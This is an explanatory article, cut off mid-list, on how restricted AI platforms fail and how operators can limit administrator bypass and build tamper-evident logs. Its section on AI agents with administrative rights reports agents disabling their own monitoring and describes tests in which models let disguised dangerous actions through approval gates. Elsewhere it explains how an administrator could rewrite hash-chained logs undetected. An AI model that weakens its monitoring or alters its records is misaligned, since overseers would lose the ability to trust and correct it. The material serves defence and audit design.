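# How restricted AI platforms fail: administrator bypass, alterable logs, hand-copied outputs and updates that restore internet access

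## What a governed AI platform restricts, and where it can fail

A governed AI platform lets people use AI models on sensitive material only through approved steps, logs their activity, and limits what enters and leaves. Hospitals, banks and defence ministries run such platforms so that staff can use language models on files that must not end up on outside computers. The platforms usually impose four restrictions: staff keep to approved workflows, an audit log records who did what and when, results leave only after a review, and the system has little or no connection to the internet. Each restriction can fail without a skilled attacker. An administrator can skip a step or edit the log, a user can copy an answer out by hand, and a software update can open a connection that the old version did not have.

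Operators seldom publish their failures, especially operators of classified systems. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from ordinary software, research data services and suppliers' manuals, and it applies to AI platforms only as far as their components are similar. Official guidance is also unfinished. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project of the US standards institute NIST, adapts the institute's general catalogue of security controls to AI (a September 2026 executive order had agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence"). Its planned use cases include assistants built on language models, but as of October 20, 2026 the project's page listed a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI.

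The most visible operator is the US government. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. The May 1 announcement mentions two kinds of network. Impact Level 6 networks hold information classified as secret, while "Impact Level 7", a label that is only partly official, refers to systems with the highest classifications (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The department's everyday platform, GenAI.mil, is secure but unclassified. It had 1.3 million users at the time of the announcement. Two months later, it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026).

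At the end of June, the data-analysis company Palantir introduced a product that runs NVIDIA's Nemotron models for government agencies on machines cut off from outside networks. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* credits Palantir's system with "architecturally enforced isolation and full auditability", but this announcement comes from a seller and cites no test of either claim.

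### One request, from login to update

In an invented example, a medicines regulator has a governed AI platform. An analyst there wants a two-page summary of sixty hospital reports about a faulty infusion pump, and the reports contain patients' names.

She logs in at a workstation on the internal network, and an identity service confirms who she is. Her request goes to the gateway, a program between users and models. The gateway checks whether she may use this project's files and whether summarising is an approved workflow for them. If both checks pass, it forwards the request to the model server, the machine that stores the model's weights and runs the model. The model then summarises the sixty reports.

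The gateway also sends an entry to the log store. In *Air-Gapped AI*, Wang (2026) says the entry should record the person's identity, the workload, the model that answered, the policy decisions, the results of any content filters and a tracing number. Wang, who writes for TrueFoundry, a company that installs these systems, says organisations in defence and regulated finance usually keep logs for seven years.

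The summary is now on the analyst's screen, but she may not yet send it to anyone outside. She submits the file to the output check, also called an airlock, where a reviewer checks it for patients' names before releasing it across the network boundary. This boundary separates the platform from everything else through firewalls, routing rules and, in the strictest case, physical disconnection.

A month later, staff administrators install a new version of the gateway and a better model. An administrator is anyone whose account can change the platform's settings, permissions, software or logs, including any employee of the supplier or the cloud host who has such an account. The analyst and the reviewer are ordinary users.

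GitLab, which makes software for programmers, publishes instructions for running its AI assistant on a similar platform with no internet access. The platform consists of a gateway, a model server and an internal registry of approved software packages. Staff carry everything in by hand, including about 48 gigabytes of weights for the model in GitLab's example. One person can enter the addresses of both the gateway and the model server in the administration menu, and so decide where users' documents go.

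GitLab's instructions also require the installer to point two settings at the organisation's own server. Otherwise, the gateway tries to reach GitLab's customer portal. On an offline network, the attempt fails and delays each request by 20 seconds. On a network that is meant to be offline but still has internet access, the attempt would presumably succeed, so there would be no delay to reveal the mistake.

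### Three arrangements sold as "private"

The network boundary in this example could be any of three different things, and suppliers call all of them "private". Cirrascale, which hosts Google's Gemini models for other organisations, advertises "True Private AI" and offers it in both connected and fully air-gapped forms, so a buyer has to ask what the system still connects to.

A platform in a supplier's cloud sends documents to the supplier's computers, and a contract limits what the supplier may do with them there. For example, a moderator for Microsoft (2026) confirmed to a customer who wanted to process personal data that the company's standard data protection terms cover its Azure OpenAI service. Under those terms, if the abuse detection system flags a possible violation, Microsoft may store a sample of the prompts and answers in the customer's region, and one of its reviewers may read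 them. Files about overdoses or assaults seem likely to trigger such a system. Customers with highly confidential data can apply to have the storage and review changed, but Microsoft grants this only to those who meet extra eligibility criteria.

A private network with a list of permitted destinations separates the machines from the public internet and limits egress, the traffic leaving the platform, to approved addresses. Wang says the list usually includes software package repositories, model services, identity providers, and collection points for telemetry, which is usage or error data that software sends to its maker. Wang adds that under some regulations such a deployment may still count as a transfer of data to the supplier. The supplier may also administer hardware kept in the customer's own building. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes a version of Gemini that runs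 on "private, Google-connected hardware" inside the customer's network. Google manages the machines, so its staff are among the platform's administrators.

A truly air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. The common glossary entry for *air gap* requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data crosses between them only manually, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. The entry does not mention radio. When members of a working group on web certificates discussed adding "or wirelessly", Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied that nothing short of physical manipulation should be able to overcome the separation.

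Even an air-gapped system depends on its supplier. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a product that needs no connection to Google. To install it, Google first surveys the site and a hardware company ships the racks. Someone must then download the software on a machine with internet access, carry it over on a portable drive, and compare its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) to confirm that the copy is intact. Wang says fully air-gapped systems typically take updates once a quarter, so the fix for a newly disclosed flaw has to wait for the next update.

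Some products sold as air-gapped still need an occasional network connection. VentureBeat's April 2026 article *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* reports that the server must reconnect to Google, over a private link, to load a new model. Customers who can never allow that get a replacement machine, and the supplier wipes the old one. The server may well meet the strict definition of an air gap between updates, but it does not during an update over the private link, so an operator who bought it for the air gap should know which update method the contract specifies.

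### Four promises and what each assumes

Whoever entrusts material to the platform relies on four promises. Each depends on an assumption that the software cannot guarantee by itself.

The workflow promise is that people can send documents to the model only through an approved step. Software enforces this rule on the analyst, but administrators control the software, so they can break the rule unless something else stops them. Administrator bypass is the use of administrative power, with or without permission, to skip a step that ordinary users must follow. For example, an engineer investigating a fault at the medicines regulator might send a test document straight to the model server, in which case the gateway checks no permission and writes no log entry. This is a bypass even if the engineer's manager approved the test.

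Log entries are supposed to stay as the system first wrote them. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an audit service as one that records the information needed to establish accountability for events and for the actions that caused them. A log cannot reliably serve that purpose if the people whose actions it records can edit it. On many systems administrators can, because they manage the storage. Linking the entries by hashes can make later changes visible, but it cannot supply an entry that the system never wrote.

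The output check reviews files, but information can also leave in people's heads, in notebooks and in photographs of screens. Our analyst can read her summary, walk to another computer and type the main points into an email without the reviewer ever seeing a file. Like theft, this is exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of protected information out of the platform, whether she meant harm or was in a hurry. Files that leave through an approved route can also cause trouble later, as the case of UK Biobank, a British health research database, shows.

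A closed network is supposed to stay closed after updates, which assumes that new versions of the software need no connections beyond those of the old ones. According to GitLab's instructions, an upgrade can change which package the system requests when it starts an automated task, so staff must check before upgrading and carry in the matching package. With older versions of that package, the task also tries to fetch a missing tool from GitLab's public site unless staff have built the tool in. Wang describes installations whose security certificates came from an internal authority but whose renewal program defaulted to a public one. Three months later, the renewal either fails or reaches the internet, and a check on installation day would not have found the problem. Default telemetry can cause the same problem.

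Updates can also be very large and done against a deadline. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon set out to replace the company's models on all its classified systems. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the work was about 90% complete and due to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The case shows that an operator may have to change the central component of an isolated platform at short notice, for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Nothing in the report suggests that a boundary failed.

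### Malice, convenience and accident

A thief, a full disk, or an engineer who temporarily switched off logging because the system was slow can each cause a gap in the log. The log may look the same in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

Security terms tend to describe deliberate wrongdoing. Shirey defines an attack as an intentional act to evade security services and violate a system's policy, and an inside attack as one by someone who uses authorised access in an unapproved way. The engineer's action arguably fits these definitions, although he meant no harm. The full disk fits neither, so an operator who tests the platform only against attackers will miss it.

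An operator needs controls that work even if the administrator is malicious: a second person's approval for sensitive changes, and a copy of the evidence stored where the administrator cannot access it. These controls take staff time every day, even when nobody is dishonest.

Accidents are easier to find because nobody is hiding them. Wang says the accident that most often breaks an air gap in practice involves document search. To search by meaning, software first converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and some programming libraries send the text to a cloud service for this by default. Teams have discovered the fault when network monitoring showed a supposedly isolated system looking up OpenAI's address. Wang gives no count of such cases, and TrueFoundry sells a solution to the problem, but the mechanism is plausible and easy to check for. The suggested remedy is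 to run the software first in a connected test environment, without real data, and to treat every unexpected outbound connection as a fault to fix before installation.

Workarounds are harder to prevent when people use them for convenience, because the reason for them persists. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid AI subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to other programs or to an email inbox, and that "I can't build agents", meaning AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. That last complaint seems to conflict with the War Department's figure of hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, though the official may have meant a more capable kind. The time comparison is one person's estimate, and the official did not describe taking any government material home,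 so the account is evidence of temptation, not of a leak. Still, if the difference is anything like twelvefold, stricter rules or more on-screen warnings would not remove the reason to bypass the platform, and an operator would do better to find out which tasks are slow and build approved workflows for them.

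## Limiting what administrators can change alone

The engineer who sent a test document straight to the model server bypassed the gateway because his job gave him an account behind it. Administrators can bypass it in other ways, and some of these leave a log that looks normal.

### Forms of bypass

The most obvious way for an administrator to bypass the gateway is to log in directly to the model server or the document database. Somebody has to be able to do this because both need maintenance. The gateway logs none of what they do there, but an investigator might still notice that the model server was busy while the gateway was forwarding nothing.

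An administrator can also bypass a restriction by changing a permission or policy, doing the work, and then changing the setting back. For example, administrators can add themselves to a project or add a workflow to the approved list. The work then appears in the log as a permitted request from a permitted user. Only records of the two setting changes would reveal the bypass, and some products do not record every administrative action.

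If three engineers share the password to one account called "admin", the log shows what "admin" did, but nobody can tell which of them did it. A borrowed personal account is worse, because the log then lists the actions under the wrong person's name.

Operators often keep an emergency account with full rights in case the normal login service fails. Once the service is working again, nobody treats closing the account as urgent, so it may stay active for months, and anyone who remembers the password can use it.

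A senior person can get an exception to the rules without technical skill or an administrative account. A director asks for something the rules forbid everyone else, and the staff who enforce the rules work for the director. The paperwork for the exception may be in order.

### Why software cannot bind the people who edit it

The gateway's permission check consists of a program and a file of rules. The program refuses any workflow that the rules do not list, and an analyst cannot override this because she cannot write to either file. An administrator who can write to them can add the workflow to the rules, remove the check, or reinstall an old version of the gateway that lacked it. NIST counts "disabling, circumventing, or altering" security controls among the privileged functions, and tells organisations to prevent ordinary users from executing those functions. It cannot ban everyone from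 altering the controls, since somebody has to repair them when they break.

Keeping the rules on another machine helps protect them from people who have no account there. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway for AI agents that keeps the rules, the users' keys and the passwords for other services on a host where the agent has no login. Kodathala concedes that anyone who takes over that host defeats the design. An agent can also bypass the gateway. In tests with two agent programs whose built-in tools were still switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. An engineer with a direct login to the model server can bypass it too.

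The second machine also has an administrator, and so would a third, so adding software only shifts the problem to another administrator. The operator has to divide authority between people, so that no one who can change a rule can also hide the change, or so that changing a rule takes two people.

### The exception at CISA

The best-documented recent exception for a senior person comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure. The exception was for public ChatGPT, so no governed AI platform failed, but CISA was using the same kind of restriction. It blocked outside AI services for most staff and had an approved internal chatbot, DHSChat, that keeps what users type inside federal networks.

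Madhu Gottumukkala became CISA's acting director in May 2025. Politico reported on January 27, 2026 that soon after he arrived he had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, then blocked for most employees. That summer he uploaded unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only". According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), which retells Politico's account, security sensors detected the uploads in August and produced several automated warnings in the first week alone. Senior DHS officials then reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm, but their conclusions are not public. One official told Politico that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get the tool and then abused it.

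CISA spokeswoman Marci McCarthy defended him, saying he had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". She also said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees had as well. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, pointed out that this date conflicts with warnings in early August. The alerts may have lagged behind the uploads, though two weeks or more is a long lag for an automated sensor. One side may have the date wrong, or the access may have outlasted the exception. If the software had enforced an end date for the exception and logged it, the agency could have settled the question by publishing that log entry.

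Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on February 5 with eight questions and a deadline of February 19. He asked why the acting director had sought permission, what "short-term and limited" had meant, what the actual scope was, and whether anyone had given him guidance. He also requested the list of uploaded documents and an unredacted copy of the review, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. CISA does not appear to have published a reply. The questions make a decent template for the form an organisation should fill in before granting such an exception.

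Detection seems to have worked here, since the sensors flagged the head of the agency as they would have flagged anyone else. The review of his conduct was the weaker point. Gottumukkala discussed the incident with CISA's chief information officer, Robert Costello. He later tried to remove Costello from that post, but other political appointees stopped him. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reports that in February DHS moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters and that Costello was also reassigned. Neither account says that the uploads caused any of these moves. Still, an official is badly placed to review someone who can have him removed, and DHS was right to take the matter above the agency.

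### Countermeasures, in the order to apply them

Before an operator can divide administrative powers, it has to list them all. NIST's guidance on least privilege, the principle that people get only the access their tasks require, includes many of them: creating accounts, setting permissions, choosing which events the system logs, configuring intrusion detection, and accessing firewall rules and cryptographic keys. A governed AI platform adds others, such as replacing the model's weights, logging in to the model server, and releasing files from the output check.

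The list must name the people who hold each power, including those employed by other organisations. Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA again in June 2026 because a contractor's employee had reportedly kept passwords and cloud keys for the agency's systems in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. NIST has an optional rule against giving outsiders privileged access, but it lets an organisation treat contractors as insiders. An organisation can therefore follow the rule and still forget that a supplier's engineer is one of its administrators.

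Once the operator has the list, it can separate the roles. Under AC-5, the control called "Separation of Duties" in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, the organisation documents which duties need different people and then defines access rights to match, so that the system enforces the separation. NIST says explicitly that the staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. It also warns that violations can span systems. An engineer may have modest rights on both the gateway and the log store that together let him hide what he did, and neither system's own list of users would show this.

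Under AC-5, each organisation writes its own list of duties to separate, so a platform can formally comply with a very short list. A buyer who reads that a product or operator "implements AC-5" should ask to see that list. myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*, a web copy of the control, marks it only for the moderate and high levels, so systems with low security needs may not have to implement it.

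Some powers remain dangerous however the operator distributes them. For these, NIST offers dual authorisation, also called two-person control. One version covers chosen commands, and another covers changes to chosen components. *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces the wording of the second, under which two qualified people approve and implement a change, and both have the skill to judge whether it matches what was agreed. On a governed AI platform, a new gateway version, a new approved workflow and any change to logging seem obvious candidates for dual authorisation.

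A second approval gives little protection if it is vague. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built an approval system for AI agents and found two faults in early versions. The system checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so the file could change after approval. Approvals also remained valid after use, and the system stopped only 77.8% of attempts to reuse them. It stopped all such attempts once each approval was limited to a single use. Human approvals often have both faults. An email that reads "fine, go ahead with the new gateway" covers whatever the engineer installs, and he can use it again next month. It would be better for the approver to sign the hash of the exact package, with the approval valid for only one installation.

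Access should also expire. NIST tells organisations to review privileges periodically and remove those that people no longer need, but somebody has to remember to do the review. If an administrator's extra rights lapse after four hours, they end even if nobody remembers to remove them. Expiry also limits the damage from leaked passwords and keys. In the GitHub case, the exposed cloud keys reportedly stayed valid for 48 hours after the repository went offline. Expiry does cause some irritation, since administrators must request rights again and can lose them partway through a long repair. An operator should apply the same limit to exceptions for senior staff and set the end date in the software, not only in a memo.

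Where a supplier or cloud company runs the machines, the customer should hold the encryption keys. Otherwise the host can open the stored files, or a court can make it do so. TechRepublic notes that Microsoft has confirmed it can hand over recovery keys for BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, under a warrant if the keys are stored in its cloud. Keeping the keys on the customer's own hardware prevents the host from opening stored files this way. It does less to protect a request in progress, because an ordinary model server has to work on readable text, which the host's administrators may be able to see. If the customer loses the only key, the files can no longer be recovered.

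Emergency access suspends all the controls above, so an emergency account should trigger an alert as soon as someone uses it and close automatically after a few hours. Within a day or two, someone who did not use the account should compare the logged actions with what the emergency required, confirm that the account is closed, and change the password. If the reviewer finds an emergency every week, the normal approval route is probably too slow, and the operator should fix that first.

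### A worked example with five roles and six powers

Suppose five people have administrative accounts at the medicines regulator from the infusion pump example: a platform engineer, a security officer, a storage administrator, a records officer, and an engineer at the supplier. Four of the six powers change something on the platform: altering the gateway's software, changing permissions and workflows, logging in to the model server, and creating accounts or resetting passwords. The other two, switching logging on or off and deleting log entries, affect the record.

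The regulator looks for anyone who can make a change and also suppress or erase the record of it. It also looks for anyone who can both suppress and erase records, since that person could switch logging off and then delete the entry that shows it. In the table, "keeps" means the person had the power at the start and still has it after the reassignment, and a dash means the person never had it.

| Power | Platform engineer | Security officer | Storage administrator | Records officer | Supplier's engineer |
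|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the gateway's software | keeps | – | – | – | keeps |
| Change permissions and workflows | – | keeps | – | – | – |
| Log in to the model server | keeps | – | loses | – | – |
| Create accounts, reset passwords | – | keeps | – | – | – |
| Switch logging on or off | loses | – | – | gains | loses |
| Delete log entries | – | loses | keeps | – | – |

At the start, four of the five fail the test. The platform engineer can switch off logging, alter the gateway and switch logging on again. So can the supplier's engineer, because somebody copied the support account from the platform engineer's. The security officer can grant herself a permission and delete the entry that shows it. The storage administrator still has a login to the model server that he once needed to replace a disk, so he can use the model there and then delete the record of his login. The records officer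 passes because that role can read the log but cannot change anything.

The regulator takes control of the logging switch from both engineers and gives it to the records officer. The security officer can no longer delete log entries. The storage administrator still can, because he has to clear out old entries when the retention period ends, but he gives up his login to the model server. Nobody in the table now has a forbidden combination of permissions.

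But administrators can use some of their remaining powers to gain others, so the regulator has to go through the table again and check for this. The security officer can reset the storage administrator's password, log in as him, and delete log entries. To prevent this, the log store needs its own accounts, which the platform's password system cannot reset. Both engineers can install a gateway that writes no log entries, which gives them back the ability to turn off logging. The regulator therefore requires the security officer to approve the hash of each new gateway version before anyone can install it.

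The platform engineer's login to the model server is harder to control because it bypasses the gateway. The regulator can make the login expire after each repair and have the server send its records to the log store as it creates them. With full rights on the server, the engineer could stop it from sending records, but he could not change or delete the login entry already in the log store, and the gap after it would look suspicious.

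After the second pass, no single person at the regulator can both make a change and erase all trace of it, but the security officer and the storage administrator could still do so together. Whether the storage administrator should be able to delete recent entries at all is a question of log design.

### Small teams, collusion and emergencies

A clinic with two IT staff cannot fill five roles. If it can separate only one responsibility, it should separate control of the log. The two staff run the platform, and someone outside the team, perhaps a compliance officer or a partner hospital, holds a copy of the log that neither can alter. This makes a bad change hard to hide, though it does not prevent one. The clinic can also reduce the number of powers administrators have, for example by keeping the list of workflows fixed between quarterly updates.

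Finding a second approver is difficult for such a team. The head of nursing can approve who sees which patients' files, but she cannot tell whether a new gateway version still checks permissions, so her approval of it would be a formality. An engineer at the supplier could judge it, but that would involve another outsider. The time required is a smaller obstacle. If the team makes twenty sensitive changes a month and each takes fifteen minutes to check, the second person spends five hours a month. Having that person available on the day of a change is likely to be a bigger problem than the five hours.

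Separation of duties works only if people do not conspire. NIST says its control for this, AC-5, reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Its guidance on dual authorisation suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely. Rotation needs more trained people, so the teams that already have the fewest checks cannot use it.

An approver who agrees to everything because the requester is a friend or the boss is probably more common than one who conspires with the requester. Approvers should therefore sit outside the requester's line of management, and someone should occasionally check how many requests each approver accepts and refuses. An approver who has accepted three hundred changes and refused none may not be reading the requests, although the requests may all have been sound.

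Two-person control also delays urgent work. According to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST asks organisations to consider this risk where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. If the regulator learns on a Saturday night that infusion pumps are giving patients the wrong dose, and a faulty rule is making the gateway reject every request, the engineer should not have to wait until Monday for a second signature. He should use the emergency account and explain why afterwards. If the operator forbids this, its engineers will probably keep a private way in that triggers no alert and never expires.

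The emergency account should still have limits, however. The regulator can leave out the power to delete log entries, since this is hardly ever urgent in the way that repairing a rule on Saturday night may be. This keeps the evidence for the later review.

### AI agents with administrative rights

Some administrators are now AI agents. An operator may let an agent install packages, repair settings or manage files through an account with the same powers as a human engineer's. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. An agent with administrative rights therefore needs its own column in the regulator's table and should hold neither of the powers over the record.

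Telling the agent to ask first is a poor substitute. Jing instructed three language models from different makers to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then tested each on 150 cases, five times per case. The models let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to disguise one. They were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Kodathala similarly tested fifteen models against eight attacks and found refusal rates from 38% to 100%, with the most expensive model refusing only half.

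Jing's alternative divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate then allows the action, denies it, or asks a human, and it treats silence as a refusal. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 fixed rules and no language model. An executor checks the approval again and runs exactly the file the gate approved. An auditor later reviews the record of these steps. The arrangement was inspired by imperial China, where one department drafted orders, a second reviewed them and a third carried them out.

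Of 117 disguised attacks that could actually run, 98.3% succeeded when the agent acted directly. A simple command filter cut this to 43.6%, and the full set of four roles cut it to 30.8%. When Jing added a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on where a program may write, the rate fell to 7.7%. Much of the protection came from this fairly ordinary technical barrier, and an operator who copied the four roles without it would still let through almost a third of these attacks.

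The drawbacks are moderate. The system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%) because the gate permitted work in folders that the sandbox did not. Matching their permissions more closely should allow some of these tasks to run. When several processes wrote to the log at once, about 10% of entries were lost with two writers and 31% with eight. Making the writers take turns stopped the losses, but each write then took about four and a half times as long. Searches also slowed as the log grew. Finding the oldest of 50,000 entries took two-thirds of a second, which a faster search method cut to about a quarter of a second. A system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 entries within a month or two.

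The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 succeeded, almost the same rate, but they were not the five the simulation had predicted. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than any prediction about a particular attack. In one test without the sandbox, two attacks reached Jing's live installation and deleted a protected file, which had to be restored. The experiments also revealed four programming faults that reading the design had not revealed. One was a broken function that refused everything, which made the system look stricter than it was meant to be.

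Jing assumes throughout that the agent cannot alter the gate, its rules or the log. An operator can ensure this by giving the agent no account on the machines that hold them. The assumption is false for the human engineer who maintains those machines, so these results are little evidence of how well separation of duties restrains people.

Jing did not test collusion among agents, which takes a different form from collusion among people. A human cannot approve his own request, but an agent can send its request to another agent, which may run on the same model and read the same misleading document. The second approver for an agent's change should therefore be a fixed program or a person. But Jing notes that people can be persuaded. In Jing's system, an agent working alongside a user may ask for wider access than the sandbox allows, and the user decides. Jing did not measure how often users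 approve these requests.

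## Keeping logs that administrators cannot rewrite unnoticed

The storage administrator at the medicines regulator can still delete log entries. If the log is an ordinary database table or a plain text file, he can delete them before their retention period ends. He can also change "security officer" to "analyst" in one of yesterday's entries and save the log, leaving no trace of the original text.

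An administrator can also delete a row, cut off the end of the log and blame a full disk, or restore a backup that predates the entry. The least conspicuous method is to shorten the retention period, for example from seven years to thirty days. The platform's clean-up program then deletes the evidence overnight, and the change looks like an attempt to save disk space, which may in fact be the reason for it. Operators should therefore treat permission to change the retention period as permission to delete log entries. Many databases also keep an internal record of changes, but the same administrator usually manages that record.

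### The Horizon case

The UK Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, shows why administrators should not be able to rewrite records unnoticed. Fujitsu ran the system, and Post Office branches kept their accounts on it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster, the person running the branch, to pay it. In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, edit and delete transactions in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. An inserted transaction could look like the subpostmaster's own.

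Fujitsu kept no log of its privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the log recorded only when they logged on and off, not what they did in between. Staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, roughly once every working day, and the court heard very little about why. Staff also completed a fair amount of the paperwork for changes to branch data after making the changes, and in many cases the person who requested a change was also meant to monitor it. An outside audit had recorded the weak controls by 2011, but Fujitsu seems to have corrected them only in about 2017.

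These findings concern altered accounts and missing logs, not a rewritten audit log. However, according to a draft litigation paper published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the staff who could change branch data "may also have access" to the store of audit data. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for that data and pay for it, and subpostmasters could look up their own transactions for only 42 days, later 60. An analyst accused by the regulator of opening the wrong file would be in a similar position if the only evidence were a table that the regulator's staff could edit.

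### A hash chain over four entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on every entry before it. The rule is:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two vertical lines join the second text to the end of the first. The system stores h(i) beside entry i. The first entry has no predecessor, so the system uses an agreed starting value, h(0), such as a row of zeros.

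Suppose the regulator's log contains four entries:

1. 09:00: The analyst logs in.
2. 09:04: The security officer adds herself to the infusion pump project.
3. 09:07: The model summarises sixty reports for the analyst.
4. 09:12: The reviewer releases the summary.

This example uses invented four-character hashes, though a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters. Hashing the starting value with entry 1 gives 7c1e. Hashing 7c1e with entry 2 gives b90a, and continuing through entries 3 and 4 gives 42d7 and e635. To check the log, a program repeats these steps from the beginning and compares each result with the stored hash.

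The security officer, who had no legitimate reason to add herself, persuades the storage administrator to change entry 2 to "The analyst opens the infusion pump project". The checking program now computes 1f88 for entry 2 but finds b90a stored beside it, so it reports a break. If the administrator replaces b90a with 1f88, the program reports the break at entry 3 instead, because the value stored there, 42d7, was computed from b90a.

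But the administrator can recompute the hashes of entries 3 and 4 too, so that the whole log passes the check. The formula contains no secret, and a computer can redo a million hashes in seconds. He can also delete entries 2, 3 and 4, because the one remaining entry is still a valid chain. The log then looks as if the system stopped just after nine.

Both tricks can be detected with an external anchor, which is a copy of the log's latest hash held by a party that the platform's administrators do not control. At 09:15, before anyone changed anything, the platform had sent the regulator's outside auditor a record of the log's length, four entries, and its latest hash, e635.

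| State of the log | h(1) | h(2) | h(3) | h(4) | Check of the log alone | Comparison with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7c1e | b90a | 42d7 | e635 | passes | matches |
| Entry 2 edited, hashes left as they were | 7c1e | b90a | 42d7 | e635 | fails at entry 2 | matches |
| Entry 2 edited, later hashes recomputed | 7c1e | 1f88 | 9d53 | c06b | passes | fails |
| Entries 2 to 4 deleted | 7c1e | – | – | – | passes | fails |

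The auditor has to run both checks, because the clumsy edit in the second row still matches the anchor. The auditor also needs the number of entries, because the latest hash changes with every new entry. Tomorrow the auditor will check whether the hash at position 4 is still e635.

Unaltered logs can fail the check as well. The hash matches only if the program turns an entry into exactly the same bytes every time, so an upgrade that reorders the fields or writes 1.0 as 1 will change it. To prevent this, the tamper-evident log for AI agents in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores entries in a format with fixed rules for field order and numbers. Without such rules, administrators get used to false alarms and may ignore a real one.

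### Logs that stop at the chain

Some systems advertise a tamper-evident log but leave the operator to arrange an outside record to check it against. One is BioFirewall, a program that screens genome-editing plans drawn up by AI agents. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) write in *BioFirewall* that, in the current release, the log and the program that checks it are under the same administrative control. Whoever has that control can shorten the log, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. The chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without special rights, "but not a privileged rewrite". The software can compare the log with a hash and an entry count held outside the system, but the operator has to find someone to keep them.

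Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway also leaves this job to the operator, who must request the latest hash and store it elsewhere. Buyers of a product advertised as "tamper-evident" should ask who holds the latest hash and when that person last compared it with the log.

BioFirewall can also compute the chain with a secret key, so that a storage administrator who can write to the log but does not have the key cannot recompute the hashes. This would have stopped the plot at the regulator, unless the platform engineer had joined it, because he maintains the logging program, which needs the key. A keyed chain does not reveal truncation either, because the shortened log still has its original, valid hashes.

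### How much an anchor leaves exposed

An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the platform sent it. If the platform logs 200 events a minute and sends an anchor every 10 minutes, an administrator can rewrite up to 2,000 recent entries unnoticed. Sending one every minute reduces this to 200. On an air-gapped platform, someone might carry the latest hash out on paper once a day, which leaves up to 288,000 entries exposed.

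An administrator who knows the anchoring schedule can do something forbidden just after one anchor and remove the evidence from the log before the next. The platform can make this harder by sending an extra anchor immediately after every sensitive event, such as a permission change or a login to the emergency account. These events are rare, so the extra anchors add almost no overhead.

The administrator can also stop the anchors. If the connection to the auditor is down from six in the evening until eight the next morning, the administrator can change 168,000 entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an operator may delay anchors on purpose, and that someone outside has to watch for this. The auditor's system should raise an alarm when an anchor is, say, five minutes late. Someone should investigate every late anchor, even though most will have ordinary causes.

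When a comparison fails, the earliest change lies between the last anchor that matches and the first that does not, so the investigator has at most 2,000 entries to search for it. The original entries can't be recovered from the anchors, so to see them the regulator needs a second copy of the log that the administrator could not alter.

Neither the anchor nor the copy reveals whether an entry was false when it was written. An administrator who takes over the logging program can make it record invented events from then on, and the system will hash and anchor them like any others. An anchor also does not reveal actions that the platform never logged.

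### Proving one entry among a million

Suppose a hospital disputes whether the reviewer approved the summary before it left, and the regulator wants to show a court the log entry. The log has 1,048,576 entries, covering just over three and a half days, and the auditor holds only the final hash. With a simple chain, the regulator would have to hand over the disputed entry and every later one so that the court could recompute the final hash. At 512 bytes per entry, that could exceed 500 megabytes, most of it about other people's work.

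A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The system hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which is the root. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the steps are:

- ab = H(a || b) and cd = H(c || d)
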